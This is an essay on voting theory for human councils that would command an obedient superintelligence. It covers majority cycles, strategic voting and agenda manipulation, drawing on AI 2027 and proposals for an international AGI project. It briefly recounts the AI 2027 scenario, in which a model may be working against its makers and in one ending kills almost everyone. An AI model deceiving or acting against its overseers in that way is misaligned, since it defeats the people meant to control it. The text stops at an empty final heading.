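# Preference cycles and strategic voting in councils that command a superintelligence

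## Councils in command of a superintelligence, and what a voting rule must do

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far more capable than the best humans at every kind of intellectual work. Much of the writing about such systems asks whether they would obey anyone. Suppose that one obeys a council, a small group of people whose joint decisions it carries out, and that the members want different things. Some procedure must then combine their wishes into a single order before the AI can do what the council wants.

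Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such procedures. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern (2026) argues that conflicts over how an AI system should behave are social choice problems. The theory's best-known results are discouraging, and they apply to groups of three voters as well as to electorates of millions. For example, majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is called a majority cycle.

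An AI agent may already answer to its developer, the organisation that deploys it, an operator and an end user. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats whose interests come first as a governance choice that engineering alone cannot settle. Rank can settle some of these conflicts, but council members of equal rank need another method, usually a vote. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes human disagreement about AI behaviour as fundamentally unsolvable, and gives voting as one example of how to manage it that many institutions already accept.

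### A committee in a scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the more detailed pictures of such a council. It is a fictional month-by-month account of an American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems overtake human researchers during 2027. In October of that year a whistleblower leaks evidence that the newest model may be working against its makers, and the US government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The story has two endings from that point. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. In the other, two votes change, the committee votes 6–4 to press on, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone.

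The slowdown committee later grows to between ten and twenty people, made up of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Its formally approved orders now outrank those of any single project leader. The full committee must also sign off on changes to the "Spec", the document that sets out the AI's goals and principles. If that means every member must sign, each member can veto changes to the AI's basic instructions, although a bare majority was enough for the decision to slow down. Another rule lets all committee members, their staff and their AI assistants read the logs of every conversation with the AI, so that nobody can secretly get superintelligent help to plot against a colleague.

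Kokotajlo and colleagues offer this as a forecast and say more than once that they do not recommend it. Their group, the AI Futures Project, later published a plan that it does recommend, *AI 2040*, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. A critical reply, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan's international Consortium has no procedure for settling disagreements before its members start destroying one another's most valuable investments. The objection shows why a council needs a rule in advance. Members who have to invent one during a quarrel will each favour whichever rule gives them the answer they want.

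### Weighted votes among governments

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out a design for a joint project by several governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can) and then superintelligence. Nine countries would found it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would depend on investment, and the US would get 52% of them.

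Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the US usually gets its way whatever the others think. MacAskill openly accepts this in exchange for American participation and speed. Major decisions include the fundamentals of the AI's specification, the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the deployment of models. They need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine).

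The US can block any major decision, since the remaining 48% falls short of two-thirds, but it cannot pass one alone. The eight other founders hold 15% between them, which would lift an American proposal to 67%, a third of a percentage point above the threshold. Any four founders can also block a major decision, however small their shares, because that leaves only five in favour.

The draft treaty at the end of the same document omits that second protection and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Companies can buy shares in the project but cannot vote them. If the project counted only voting shares, and only the founders had joined, the US would hold 52 parts out of 67, or about 78%, and could rewrite the AI's specification by itself. MacAskill says he expects many of his specifics to be wrong, so the omission is probably unintended.

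His model is Intelsat, the organisation that Western governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision required a further 12.5% from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. Members took most decisions unanimously. We can't tell from the tally whether they rarely disagreed or whether everyone could predict how a vote would go and bargained accordingly.

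AI companies also have voting rules, but in late 2026 these mostly choose directors rather than command a model. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that seven Anthropic co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. If most of them cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. An independent trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, while a non-profit foundation appoints and removes all of OpenAI's. It is harder to establish who would have the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found no clear answer in Anthropic's prospectus.

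### Profiles, rules and ballots

The options before a council are possible orders to the AI. A *profile* lists every member's preferences over those options. An *aggregation rule* is a fixed procedure that turns the members' reported preferences into either a single order or a ranking of orders for the council as a whole.

A fixed voting rule is complete only if it gives an answer for every possible profile, meaning every combination of the members' rankings. With three options and no ties, a member can have any of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 rankings, so a council of three can present 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 different profiles. In general, *n* members and *m* options give (*m*!)ⁿ profiles. "Do whatever everyone likes best" is incomplete, because all three members share a favourite in only 24 of the 216 profiles and it gives no answer in the other 192. In those cases the AI will presumably keep doing whatever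 it was doing before, so in effect the members who prefer the status quo win. Anthropic's co-founders have closed one such gap by writing down what happens when they deadlock.

If a council asks the AI for a fair compromise, the AI still needs a rule for combining the members' preferences. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), a study of AI systems that make recommendations to groups, separates the ability to carry out a given rule from the authority to pick one. A superintelligence would have ample ability, but the members would have to grant it the authority, and different rules can produce different orders from the same profile. A rule may also be at work even if nobody chose one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that common methods of training AI on human judgments already amount to a voting rule, often by accident. That rule is close to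 the Borda count, which gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking.

Voting rules differ first in what members must report. Some use only *rankings*, such as X over Y over Z. Others use *strengths of preference*, usually given as scores. Suppose five members are choosing between two orders, P and Q. Three score P at 6 and Q at 5, and the other two score P at 0 and Q at 10. A majority vote, which uses only the rankings, selects P by three to two, while adding up the scores selects Q by 35 to 18.

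The scores hold information that the rankings lose, but they are hard to interpret. One way to measure a single member's preferences is to use gambles. If a member is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a 70% chance of X with a 30% chance of Z, then Y sits seven-tenths of the way from Z up to X on that member's own scale. This procedure doesn't show that one member's full scale covers as much real satisfaction or suffering as another's, so adding members' scores requires a further decision about how to compare people. A member who cares mildly can also write down 10 as easily as one who cares a great deal.

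That last difficulty also arises without scores. A member votes *sincerely* when the ballot matches their true preferences, and *strategically* when they choose whatever ballot they expect to bring the best result. Suppose seven members have one vote each, the option with the most votes wins, and ties go to the chair's favourite, P. Three members vote for P and three for Q. The seventh likes R best, then Q, then P. A sincere vote for R leaves P and Q tied, so P wins, but a vote for Q makes Q the winner, which the seventh member prefers. The vote for Q is a *misreport*, a ballot that differs from the member's true preferences and is meant to change the outcome. Under a *strategyproof* rule, no member could ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others did.

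The seventh member in this example is *pivotal*, meaning that their report alone changes the outcome. In the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027*, each of the six in the majority was pivotal if a tied motion fails, because one defection would have made it 5–5 and OpenBrain would have carried on as before. None of the four in the minority was pivotal. Under MacAskill's rule for ordinary decisions, the US is always pivotal and no other country ever is.

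### Why a council is not a small electorate

Most recent work that applies social choice to AI is about the wider public. For example, in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look for points in AI development where everyone affected could have a say, because a few people now make the consequential choices centrally. The same mathematics applies to a council, but several things that one can often ignore in a large election are central there.

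A council member has much more reason to vote strategically than an ordinary citizen does, because a single vote is more likely to decide the outcome in a small group. Suppose that an odd number of members vote on a yes-or-no order and that each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no. A given member is pivotal when the others split evenly, which happens half the time with three members and about a quarter of the time with eleven. With a million and one voters, it happens about once in 1,250 votes, and even a slight general lean makes it far less likely. If each voter has a 51% chance of voting yes, the probability is effectively zero. In a council of eleven, each member is still pivotal about one time in five when the lean is 60 to 40.

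Council members are also well placed to vote strategically. A strategic ballot helps only if the voter can guess how the others will vote, and a dozen people who meet every week can guess rather well. The Oversight Committee's open logs would improve those guesses, because what members ask the AI about is good evidence of what they want. The logs would also expose a member who asked the AI how best to misreport their preferences. This transparency might make voting more honest or only make strategic voting better informed, probably depending on the voting rule.

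A council also issues many orders that affect one another. In *AI 2027*, the same committee has to handle a rivalry with China, revisions to the Spec, and which presidential candidates may take campaign advice from a superintelligence. The members agree to give both major parties equal access to this advice, some out of principle and some because a disappointed colleague might go to the press. A member who loses one vote can ask for compensation in a later one, so a rule that works well on a single question may work quite differently over a long series of them.

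The stakes of a vote are also higher in such a council than in an ordinary legislature. The losing side in a legislature can wait for the next election, and can count in the meantime on courts, officials and inertia to limit what the winners do. An obedient superintelligence would not slow the winners down. Kokotajlo and colleagues judge that their committee could probably lock in its power indefinitely, perhaps after purging some of its own members. A single vote might therefore decide who takes part in all the later ones, which gives even a scrupulous member a strong motive to win it.

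### Three members and three orders

A small example shows most of what can go wrong. A council has three members, A, B and C, with equal votes. The AI has a large amount of spare industrial and computing capacity, and the council must give it one of three orders. Order X devotes the capacity to medicine, order Y devotes it to settling space, and order Z holds it in reserve.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
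|---|---|---|---|
| A | X (medicine) | Y (space settlement) | Z (reserve) |
| B | Y (space settlement) | Z (reserve) | X (medicine) |
| C | Z (reserve) | X (medicine) | Y (space settlement) |

Each of these rankings is reasonable. A wants to cure diseases and regards idle capacity as waste. B cares most about the distant future and would rather save the capacity for settling space later than use it for medicine now. C is cautious and prefers waiting, finds medicine tolerable, and ranks settlement last because nobody could undo it. Each member knows how the other two rank the options.

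## Majority cycles: when no order is the council's favourite

Suppose that A, B and C vote on their three orders two at a time. Medicine (X) beats space settlement (Y) by 2–1, with the votes of A and C. Settlement beats the reserve (Z) by 2–1, with the votes of A and B. But the reserve beats medicine by 2–1, with the votes of B and C, although medicine would win if the council's preferences worked like one person's.

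Whichever order the council picks, two of its three members prefer the same other order. The council therefore has no *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who recommended pairwise majority votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts that he noticed in the same work that these votes can form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Each member's own preferences are consistent, but the majorities form a cycle because each is made up of a different pair of members.

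A cycle like this cannot happen with two options. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that gives an answer for every profile, treats all members alike, treats both options alike and always responds to a change of votes in the right direction. The case for majority voting is therefore very strong for a single yes-or-no question. Cycles can arise when a council treats a choice among three orders as a series of such questions.

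Unlike a tie, a cycle has a clear winner in every pairwise vote, and the margins can be large. If 99 members were split into three equal groups, one with A's ranking, one with B's and one with C's, the same cycle would appear with majorities of 66 to 33. In a tie with two members for P and two for Q, by contrast, one member can settle the vote by switching.

Strong disagreement does not always produce a cycle, either. Suppose C now likes space settlement (Y) a little more and ranks the orders Z, Y, X. The three members still have three different favourites, but Y beats X with the votes of B and C, and beats Z with the votes of A and B. Swapping one member's second and third choices has made settlement a Condorcet winner.

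### Dividing a resource

Some questions produce cycles almost regardless of who sits on the council. Suppose the members must divide 100 units of computing capacity among three projects, one for each of them, and each wants as much as possible for their own. Take any division at all. At least one member has a positive share, and the other two can propose to split that share between themselves. Both of them gain, so the proposal passes by 2–1. Every division therefore loses to some other division, and a council can easily vote its way back to where it began:

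| Division in force | A | B | C | Who votes to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 34 | 33 | 33 | A and B |
| After one vote | 50 | 50 | 0 | B and C |
| After two votes | 0 | 60 | 40 | A and C |
| After three votes | 10 | 0 | 90 | A and B, who restore the first division |

Larger councils have the same problem with larger majorities. In a council of ten, nine members can always gain by taking whatever the tenth holds. Members who trade votes on separate orders are also dividing up benefits, and their trades can hide the same kind of cycle.

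The argument assumes that members always want more and care only about their own share. If each member could use only 30 units, the 34–33–33 division would be stable. A superintelligence might produce enough to satisfy many ordinary wishes, though a member who wants to settle other galaxies could probably use any amount. Members may also refuse to take a colleague's share.

### How often to expect a cycle

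With three members and three orders, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a majority cycle. In six of them, each member holds a different one of the rankings X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y. In the other six, each member holds a different one of the reverse rankings, Z–Y–X, Y–X–Z and X–Z–Y. If all profiles are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18.

Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects the figures for larger groups. They rest on an assumption that theorists call *impartial culture*: each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of everyone else. The chance that no Condorcet winner exists is then:

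| Members | 3 options | 5 options | 7 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 16.0% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 20.0% | 29.6% |
| 11 | 8.0% | 22.9% | 33.8% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 25.1% | 36.9% |

The figures for three options are below one in four. Two of the eight possible patterns of results in three pairwise votes are cycles, so the chance of a cycle would be one in four if all the patterns were equally likely. Cycles are less likely than the other patterns because, as Harrison-Trainor points out, an option that beats one rival is more likely to beat the other as well, since each ballot is a consistent ranking.

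The figures in the table rise in both directions. In *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates*, Kim and Shin (2026) proved that with an odd number of voters, adding two voters or one option always makes a Condorcet winner less likely. Extra options matter more than extra members. According to *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025), Robert May showed that with three voters the chance of a Condorcet winner eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of options, so quadrupling the options halves it. Lisa Sauermann extended the result in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) to larger odd groups, where the chance falls faster. This could matter for a council whose AI can quickly draft a thousand workable orders.

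Impartial culture is assumed for mathematical convenience, however, and nobody has found a group of people who fit it. Council members share information, advisers and much of their moral outlook, so their rankings are usually related, which often makes cycles rarer. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as slow, moderate and fast development of AI, and each member has one best point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Members then have *single-peaked preferences*, and an odd-sized council always has a Condorcet winner, which is the middle member's favourite. The running example doesn't fit any such line, because the middle of three options would never be anyone's last choice, and each of X, Y and Z is somebody's last choice.

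Patterns in preferences can also make cycles more common. If each of three members independently holds one of the three rankings in the running example, with equal probability, a cycle occurs in 6 of 27 cases, or 22% of the time. Sauermann worked out the lowest chance of a Condorcet winner that any distribution of rankings can produce, and with many options it is far below the chance under impartial culture. Cycles in real councils may therefore be more or less common than the figure of 1 in 18.

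### Orders that differ in several ways

Orders to a superintelligence would rarely differ in only one respect. An order might specify both how much capacity goes to medicine and how much risk the AI may take, so each possible order is a point on a plane. Suppose each member has an ideal point and prefers orders closer to it.

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott stated when a majority can settle on a point of such a map and stay there. In essence, with an odd number of members, the point must be one member's ideal, and the others must pair off so that the ideals in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from it. Any proposal to move away then fails, because it attracts at most one member of each pair and the member at the centre opposes it. Theorists call a point that no majority wants to leave the *core*.

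For a council of three, Plott's condition means that all three ideal points must lie on one straight line. If they form a triangle instead, every order lies off the line through at least one pair of members. Moving the order to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both of them, so they will vote for the change. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, call the condition highly unlikely to hold in a large national election. A small council has fewer people to line up, but a slight change in one member's views can still break the symmetry. Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that once there is no core, some sequence of majority votes can lead almost anywhere on the map.

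Real committees are more stable than the theory of majority cycles suggests. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Fiorina and Plott had groups of five people choose a point on a blackboard by majority vote, and paid each person more the closer the result came to their own ideal point. Members could propose changes until a majority voted to adjourn. When there was a core, meaning a point that no majority would vote to replace, groups finished at it or near it. Fiorina and Plott then moved one person's ideal point slightly, which left no core, and the groups still finished in much the same area.

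Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, repeated the experiment on computers with 49 groups of five. Groups that could adjourn by majority vote finished an average of 7.7 units from the core, on a map where the most distant member's ideal point lay 131 units from the core. Moving the central member's ideal point by 15 units destroyed the core, and these groups then finished an average of 16.1 units from where it had been. Some groups did go in circles. One moved from one point to another and straight back, even though a core existed.

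Other experiments suggest that the core, even when it exists, matters less than Plott's theory implies. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), Jan Sauermann had committees with fixed preferences make repeated decisions. Their choices drifted away from the core over time, and removing the core had no noticeable effect. Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook found that groups in their vote-trading experiments reached the core less than half the time, and they likewise concluded that the existence of a core does not by itself determine what a committee chooses.

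One explanation for this stability is that members think ahead. An option *covers* a second one if it beats the second and everything that beats it also beats the second. Members then have little reason to propose the second option. *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems* reports McKelvey's later proof that, on maps like these, cooperation in small committees leads to options that nothing covers. In the experiment by Dougherty and colleagues, 15 of the 24 groups without a core ended on an uncovered option. Covering doesn't narrow the choice for A, B and C, because none of their three orders covers another.

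Another explanation is fairness. In one session with a time limit, a participant held on to the right to propose until the last seconds and then proposed his own ideal point. Two of the people who voted against the proposal would each have earned at least 58 cents more by agreeing. One of them called the idea of letting him win "utterly repulsive". Council members may care just as much about fairness, but they would have to give up much more to act on it.

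### Do cycles make majority decisions meaningless?

The political scientist William Riker thought that cycles undermine the idea of a popular will. In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), he argued that when a cycle exists, the outcome depends on procedure and manoeuvre. He added that observers usually can't tell whether one exists, because they see votes and not preferences, so any majority decision might be an accident. He also expected losers to keep looking for ways to overturn the result, and to look harder the more they hated it. His evidence included congressional votes from before the American Civil War, such as an 1846 vote on banning slavery in land taken from Mexico.

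Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He argued that Riker had credited politicians with preferences they did not hold, and that the supposed cycles disappear once we correct this error. He held that cycles are possible but so rare that we can learn little about democracy from them.

Later evidence from national elections strongly favours Mackie. In 2014 the question was still unsettled, according to Van Deemen's literature review, *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (2014). Researchers had by then examined 265 elections of various sizes and reported 25 cycles, though people are more likely to write up a cycle than its absence. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, had found a cycle in a poll on whom Danes wanted as prime minister.

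Barbaro and Kurella have since reconstructed voters' rankings from the ratings they gave each party or candidate in surveys covering 253 elections in 59 countries. They found one apparent cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it vanished when they corrected for groups under-represented in the survey. They explain the lack of cycles by arguing that voters mostly judge parties by their ideological distance from themselves, so few people rank the party in the middle last.

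The closest contest in the data shows how much this protects a large electorate. In a survey of 938 people after the 2017 Dutch election, one party narrowly led its two main rivals, and about 16 extra respondents would have been enough to turn the result into a cycle. But all 16 would have needed the same unusual ranking, which only 50 people in the survey held, whereas in a council of three a single member with such a ranking is enough to create a cycle.

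Smaller groups seem to produce more cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, looked at more than 10,000 non-political polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least ten votes, but only 2.1% of those with at least a hundred. Harrison-Trainor also lists reported cycles in the US House of Representatives and in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments, although the American one comes from Riker.

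Whether a council that commands a superintelligence would face a cycle depends largely on the question it is voting on. How fast to develop AI is close to a choice along a line, so Mackie's optimism seems reasonable there. Deciding who gets the capacity means dividing a fixed amount among the members, and elections provide little evidence about such choices because they seldom ask voters to make them. If the members are greedy enough, a cycle is certain. The laboratory committees were about the same size as the council, and their behaviour suggests that fairness and habit would restrain the members, but they were playing for only a few dollars. I expect Riker to be closer to the truth on the questions where the most is at stake.

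Some theorists see an advantage in cycles. Barbaro and Kurella cite the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who argued that cycles protect minorities because those who lose one vote can hope to join the majority in a later one. This protection works well in a parliament, but it is much less reassuring when a single order could decide who takes part in later votes.

### How large a majority rules out cycles

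A council can prevent cycles by requiring more than a bare majority to replace one order with another. Suppose the council has *n* members and a change needs *q* votes. In a cycle of *m* options, each option beats the next and the last beats the first, so there are *m* wins. Each win requires at least *q* votes, so the whole cycle requires at least *m* × *q*.

A member with a consistent ranking can support at most *m* − 1 of these comparisons, since supporting all of them would mean preferring an option to itself. The whole council can therefore supply at most (*m* − 1) × *n*. A cycle is possible only if

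*m* × *q* ≤ (*m* − 1) × *n*.

In a council of ten, like the committee in *AI 2027*, a three-option cycle needs 3*q* ≤ 20, so it can occur when six votes are required but not when seven are. A four-option cycle needs 4*q* ≤ 30, so it can occur with a requirement of seven votes but not eight. Requiring nine votes excludes every cycle of up to nine options, and with ten or more options only unanimity excludes them all. Dividing a resource is so troublesome because it offers a practically endless list of options, so only a unanimity requirement is enough.

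In a council of three, two votes are already a two-thirds majority, so a two-thirds rule would not stop the cycle among A, B and C. But a council of four that needs three votes cannot have a cycle among three options, because three-quarters is more than two-thirds.

A member with a veto also rules out cycles, so cycles are mainly a problem for councils of equals. One option can beat another only with the veto holder's support, and someone with consistent preferences can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In MacAskill's proposed project, the US has a veto over every decision that goes to a weighted vote, so those votes can't cycle.

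A high requirement leads to deadlock, which favours whatever order is already in force. If A, B and C needed unanimity, none of their three orders could replace another, so there would be no cycle, but the council would still have no favourite.

### An AI that obeys the latest majority

Suppose the council keeps majority rule, tells the AI to follow its most recent vote, and starts with the capacity in reserve. A and B vote to settle space. A and C then vote to switch to medicine, and then B and C vote to return to the reserve. If each switch wastes a tenth of the remaining capacity, the council ends up with its original order and about 73% of its original capacity (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is worse for all three members than if they had never voted.

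They might notice this and stop, but then the order they give depends on when they stop. After one vote it is settlement, after two it is medicine, and after three it is the reserve. Anyone who controls when the voting ends can choose among the three.

Dougherty and colleagues tested this power by letting the member whose ideal point lay furthest from the core decide when to adjourn. Groups with such a chair finished on average 52.7 units from the core, compared with 7.7 for groups that adjourned by majority vote, and they finished much closer to the chair's ideal. They also voted for about 32 rounds instead of 8. One chair got to propose first, asked for exactly what she wanted, won the vote and adjourned at once. Chairs who held out longer did no better on average, and one of them kept a group voting for 98 rounds.

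Some orders would end the cycle. If C is right that nobody could undo space settlement, the council could not reverse its first majority vote for it. Starting from medicine, B and C might vote for the reserve, and A and B might then replace it with settlement. C would have helped bring about the outcome C likes least. If C foresees this, C will vote to keep medicine, and it will stay in force even though B and C both prefer the reserve.

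The council could instead tell the AI to look for cycles and report them before acting. The section on *Group Decision Making* in the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes three people with these same three rankings who want a software agent to pick their holiday. It suggests that the agent might do better to tell them it can't reconcile their preferences than to choose for them. The three people can stay at home until they agree, but a superintelligence has to do something with its capacity in the meantime. If it keeps the current order in force, one member gets their favourite order and the other two get an order they would both vote to replace.

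## Control of the options, the sequence of votes and the rule itself

Before a council can vote, someone has to decide which orders the members will vote on and in what sequence. The list of orders and their sequence make up the *agenda*. A chair who controls the agenda can often choose the outcome without casting a false ballot, or any ballot at all.

Suppose A, B and C vote sincerely on two of their orders and then put the winner against the third. The order that enters last always wins. If medicine (X) faces space settlement (Y) first, X wins and then loses to the reserve (Z). A chair who wants medicine holds it back until settlement has beaten the reserve, and a chair who wants settlement holds it back until the reserve has beaten medicine.

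### Members who look ahead

Members who know one another's rankings can anticipate this. In the sequence that starts with X against Y, Z would beat X in the last vote but lose to Y, so the first vote is in effect a choice between Z and Y. A and B prefer Y. A therefore votes for Y over X, although X is A's favourite, because backing X would lead to Z, A's last choice. The council chooses settlement instead of the reserve.

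| First vote | Enters last | Winner if members vote sincerely | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | Z | Z | Y |
| Y against Z | X | X | Z |
| Z against X | Y | Y | X |

Robin Farquharson analysed this behaviour in 1969 and called it *sophisticated voting*. A's vote for Y misreports A's preference, but the chair has done nothing dishonest. When voters look ahead, the chair needs a different sequence but can still obtain any of the three orders.

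The type of vote matters as well as the sequence. According to *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (2020), Anglo-Saxon and Scandinavian legislatures use the *amendment procedure*, which pairs options off as above. Much of continental Europe uses the *successive procedure*, in which members vote on one option at a time and go on to the next only if it fails. If A, B and C used this procedure and considered X first, they would foresee that rejecting it leads to Y, so A and C would adopt X. Medicine would then win instead of settlement, even though the options come up in the same sequence as before.

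With more options, the members' foresight starts to restrict the chair. Suppose the AI is already holding the capacity in reserve (Z), and a chair without a vote wants a fourth order, W, which also holds the capacity in reserve but puts the chair's office in charge. Each member ranks W immediately below Z. If the members vote sincerely, the chair can propose Y, then X, then W, and each proposal passes by 2–1. The council ends up with W, although all three members prefer Z, the order they started with.

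This fails if the chair must announce the sequence in advance and the members look ahead. With the same sequence, they can see that adopting X in the second vote would lead to W, which loses to both Y and Z. A and B therefore vote for Y in the first round, and the council keeps it to the end. No other fixed sequence gives the chair W either, because Z covers W, meaning that Z beats W and so does Y, the only order that beats Z. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that a fixed agenda cannot lead sophisticated voters to any option that the existing order covers. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) presents this result alongside several other limits on a chair. The best outcome this chair can get is medicine, by proposing X first and then Y.

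The options that nothing covers make up the *uncovered set*. Each of them beats every other option either directly or by beating a third option that beats it, as Feld, Grofman and colleagues explain in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, found exactly which options can win under the amendment procedure when members vote with foresight. These options, now called the *Banks set*, sometimes form a smaller group than the uncovered set. One such option can be found by starting a list with any option, adding one that beats it, then one that beats both, and continuing until no option beats everything on the list. The last option added belongs to the Banks set. Here that set contains X, Y and Z, so foresight protects the members from W, but a chair can still obtain any of the three original orders.

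### McKelvey's theorem

The case of W is a small version of a result about maps of possible orders, on which each member prefers orders closer to their own ideal point. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), Richard McKelvey proved that if such a map has two or more dimensions and no core, a finite chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended this to much more general preferences, provided they vary smoothly and no two members have the same preferences in even a small part of the map.

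Suppose the three members' ideal points are 100 units from one another, and the council's current order is at the centre, 58 units from each. The chair draws a line through the ideal points of A and B, reflects the current order across it, and proposes the resulting point, moved a tiny distance back towards the line. The proposal is very slightly better for A and B, so it passes, but it is twice as far from C's ideal point as the order it replaces. The chair then does the same with the other two pairs.

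| Order in force | Distance from A's ideal | From B's | From C's | Who voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 58 | 58 | 58 | |
| After one vote | 58 | 58 | 115 | A and B |
| After two votes | 153 | 58 | 115 | B and C |
| After three votes | 153 | 208 | 115 | A and C |

In each vote, the majority gains almost nothing and the member left out loses a lot. After three votes, all three members are at least twice as far from what they want as they were at the start.

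The theorem is only about which points beat which. It gives the chair control if the members also vote *myopically*, comparing each proposal with the current order as though no more votes would follow. A would refuse the first proposal if A could see the second. Feld, Grofman and Miller add that the chair must know everyone's preferences and that the members must be willing to vote for tiny improvements. The chair must also be free to make as many proposals as it takes.

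The number of votes a chair needs to move the council away from the centre depends on how the members' ideal points are arranged. A *median line* has no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it, and the *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Feld and colleagues show that the smaller the yolk, the more votes the chair needs, and that the council's position often swings widely across the map along the way. With three members, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle of their ideal points, so if they disagree widely, the chair can move the council more easily.

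### A chair who proposes one order at a time

Many chairs don't have to publish an agenda in advance and can wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to propose next. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that this flexibility can restore the chair's power even when the members have perfect foresight. The paper's main example has the same preferences as A, B, C and the chair who wants W.

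Suppose there will be three rounds of voting. In the last round, the chair will propose whichever order the chair likes best among those that would pass, which is W if the current order is X, X if it is Y, and Y if it is Z. Working backwards, the members can see that accepting Y in the first round will lead to W, while rejecting it will lead to X. B and C prefer W to X, so they accept Y. C therefore votes for space settlement, C's last choice, to avoid X. All three would rather keep Z than end up with W, but they can't commit themselves to rejecting later proposals that two of them will like.

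Ali and colleagues prove that a chair with enough rounds always gets their favourite order if, for every other order, there is an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. This condition holds when a council divides a resource, and almost always holds when orders differ in three or more ways. A chair who can attach side benefits to proposals needs only three rounds under simple majority rule, and never has to deliver the benefits. The same method works under any voting rule that gives no single member a veto.

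The chair's power depends on a known final round. Earlier studies that Ali and colleagues discuss found that the chair has much less power when members can reopen the question forever. A chair may therefore want to invent a deadline, and a council should be suspicious of a deadline if it can't see why the AI needs its orders by then.

### The flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on how many aircraft to own and of what types. In *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977), they describe designing the agenda to produce the fleet they wanted, which the club then chose. Members voted on a series of questions, each of which divided the remaining possibilities into groups, so they never compared all the possible fleets at once.

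A success in one club might have been luck, so the researchers also ran laboratory tests in which they paid participants according to which option their group chose. The payments let them fix everyone's preferences and vary the agenda. Groups with the same preferences could reach different decisions under different agendas. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that controlling the agenda is enough to control a group's decision within a certain range of circumstances, though the limits of that range were still unknown.

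The club is good evidence that ordinary people do not automatically notice how an agenda steers the result. It is weaker evidence about a council whose members meet every week, know one another's views and can ask a superintelligence what outcome a series of questions is leading to.

### Adding and copying options

The chair may not need to control the sequence. Each of the three orders beats one of the others, so the chair can make any of them win by leaving out the one that beats it. Adding options can also work, and theorists call this *strategic nomination* when the aim is to change which of the other options wins.

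Suppose seven members each vote for one order. Four want medicine and three want space settlement. A chair who favours settlement splits medicine into two orders, one that starts with cancer and another that starts with infectious disease. If the four supporters of medicine divide evenly, each medical order gets two votes and settlement wins with three.

Under other rules, near-copies help the option they resemble. Suppose the council uses the Borda count, with one point for first place and none for second. Three members prefer X to Y and two prefer Y to X, so X wins by three points to two. Someone then adds Y′, a slightly worse version of Y that every member ranks just below it. First place now earns two points and second place one, so Y beats X by seven points to six, although no member has changed their mind about X and Y.

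### When the AI drafts the options

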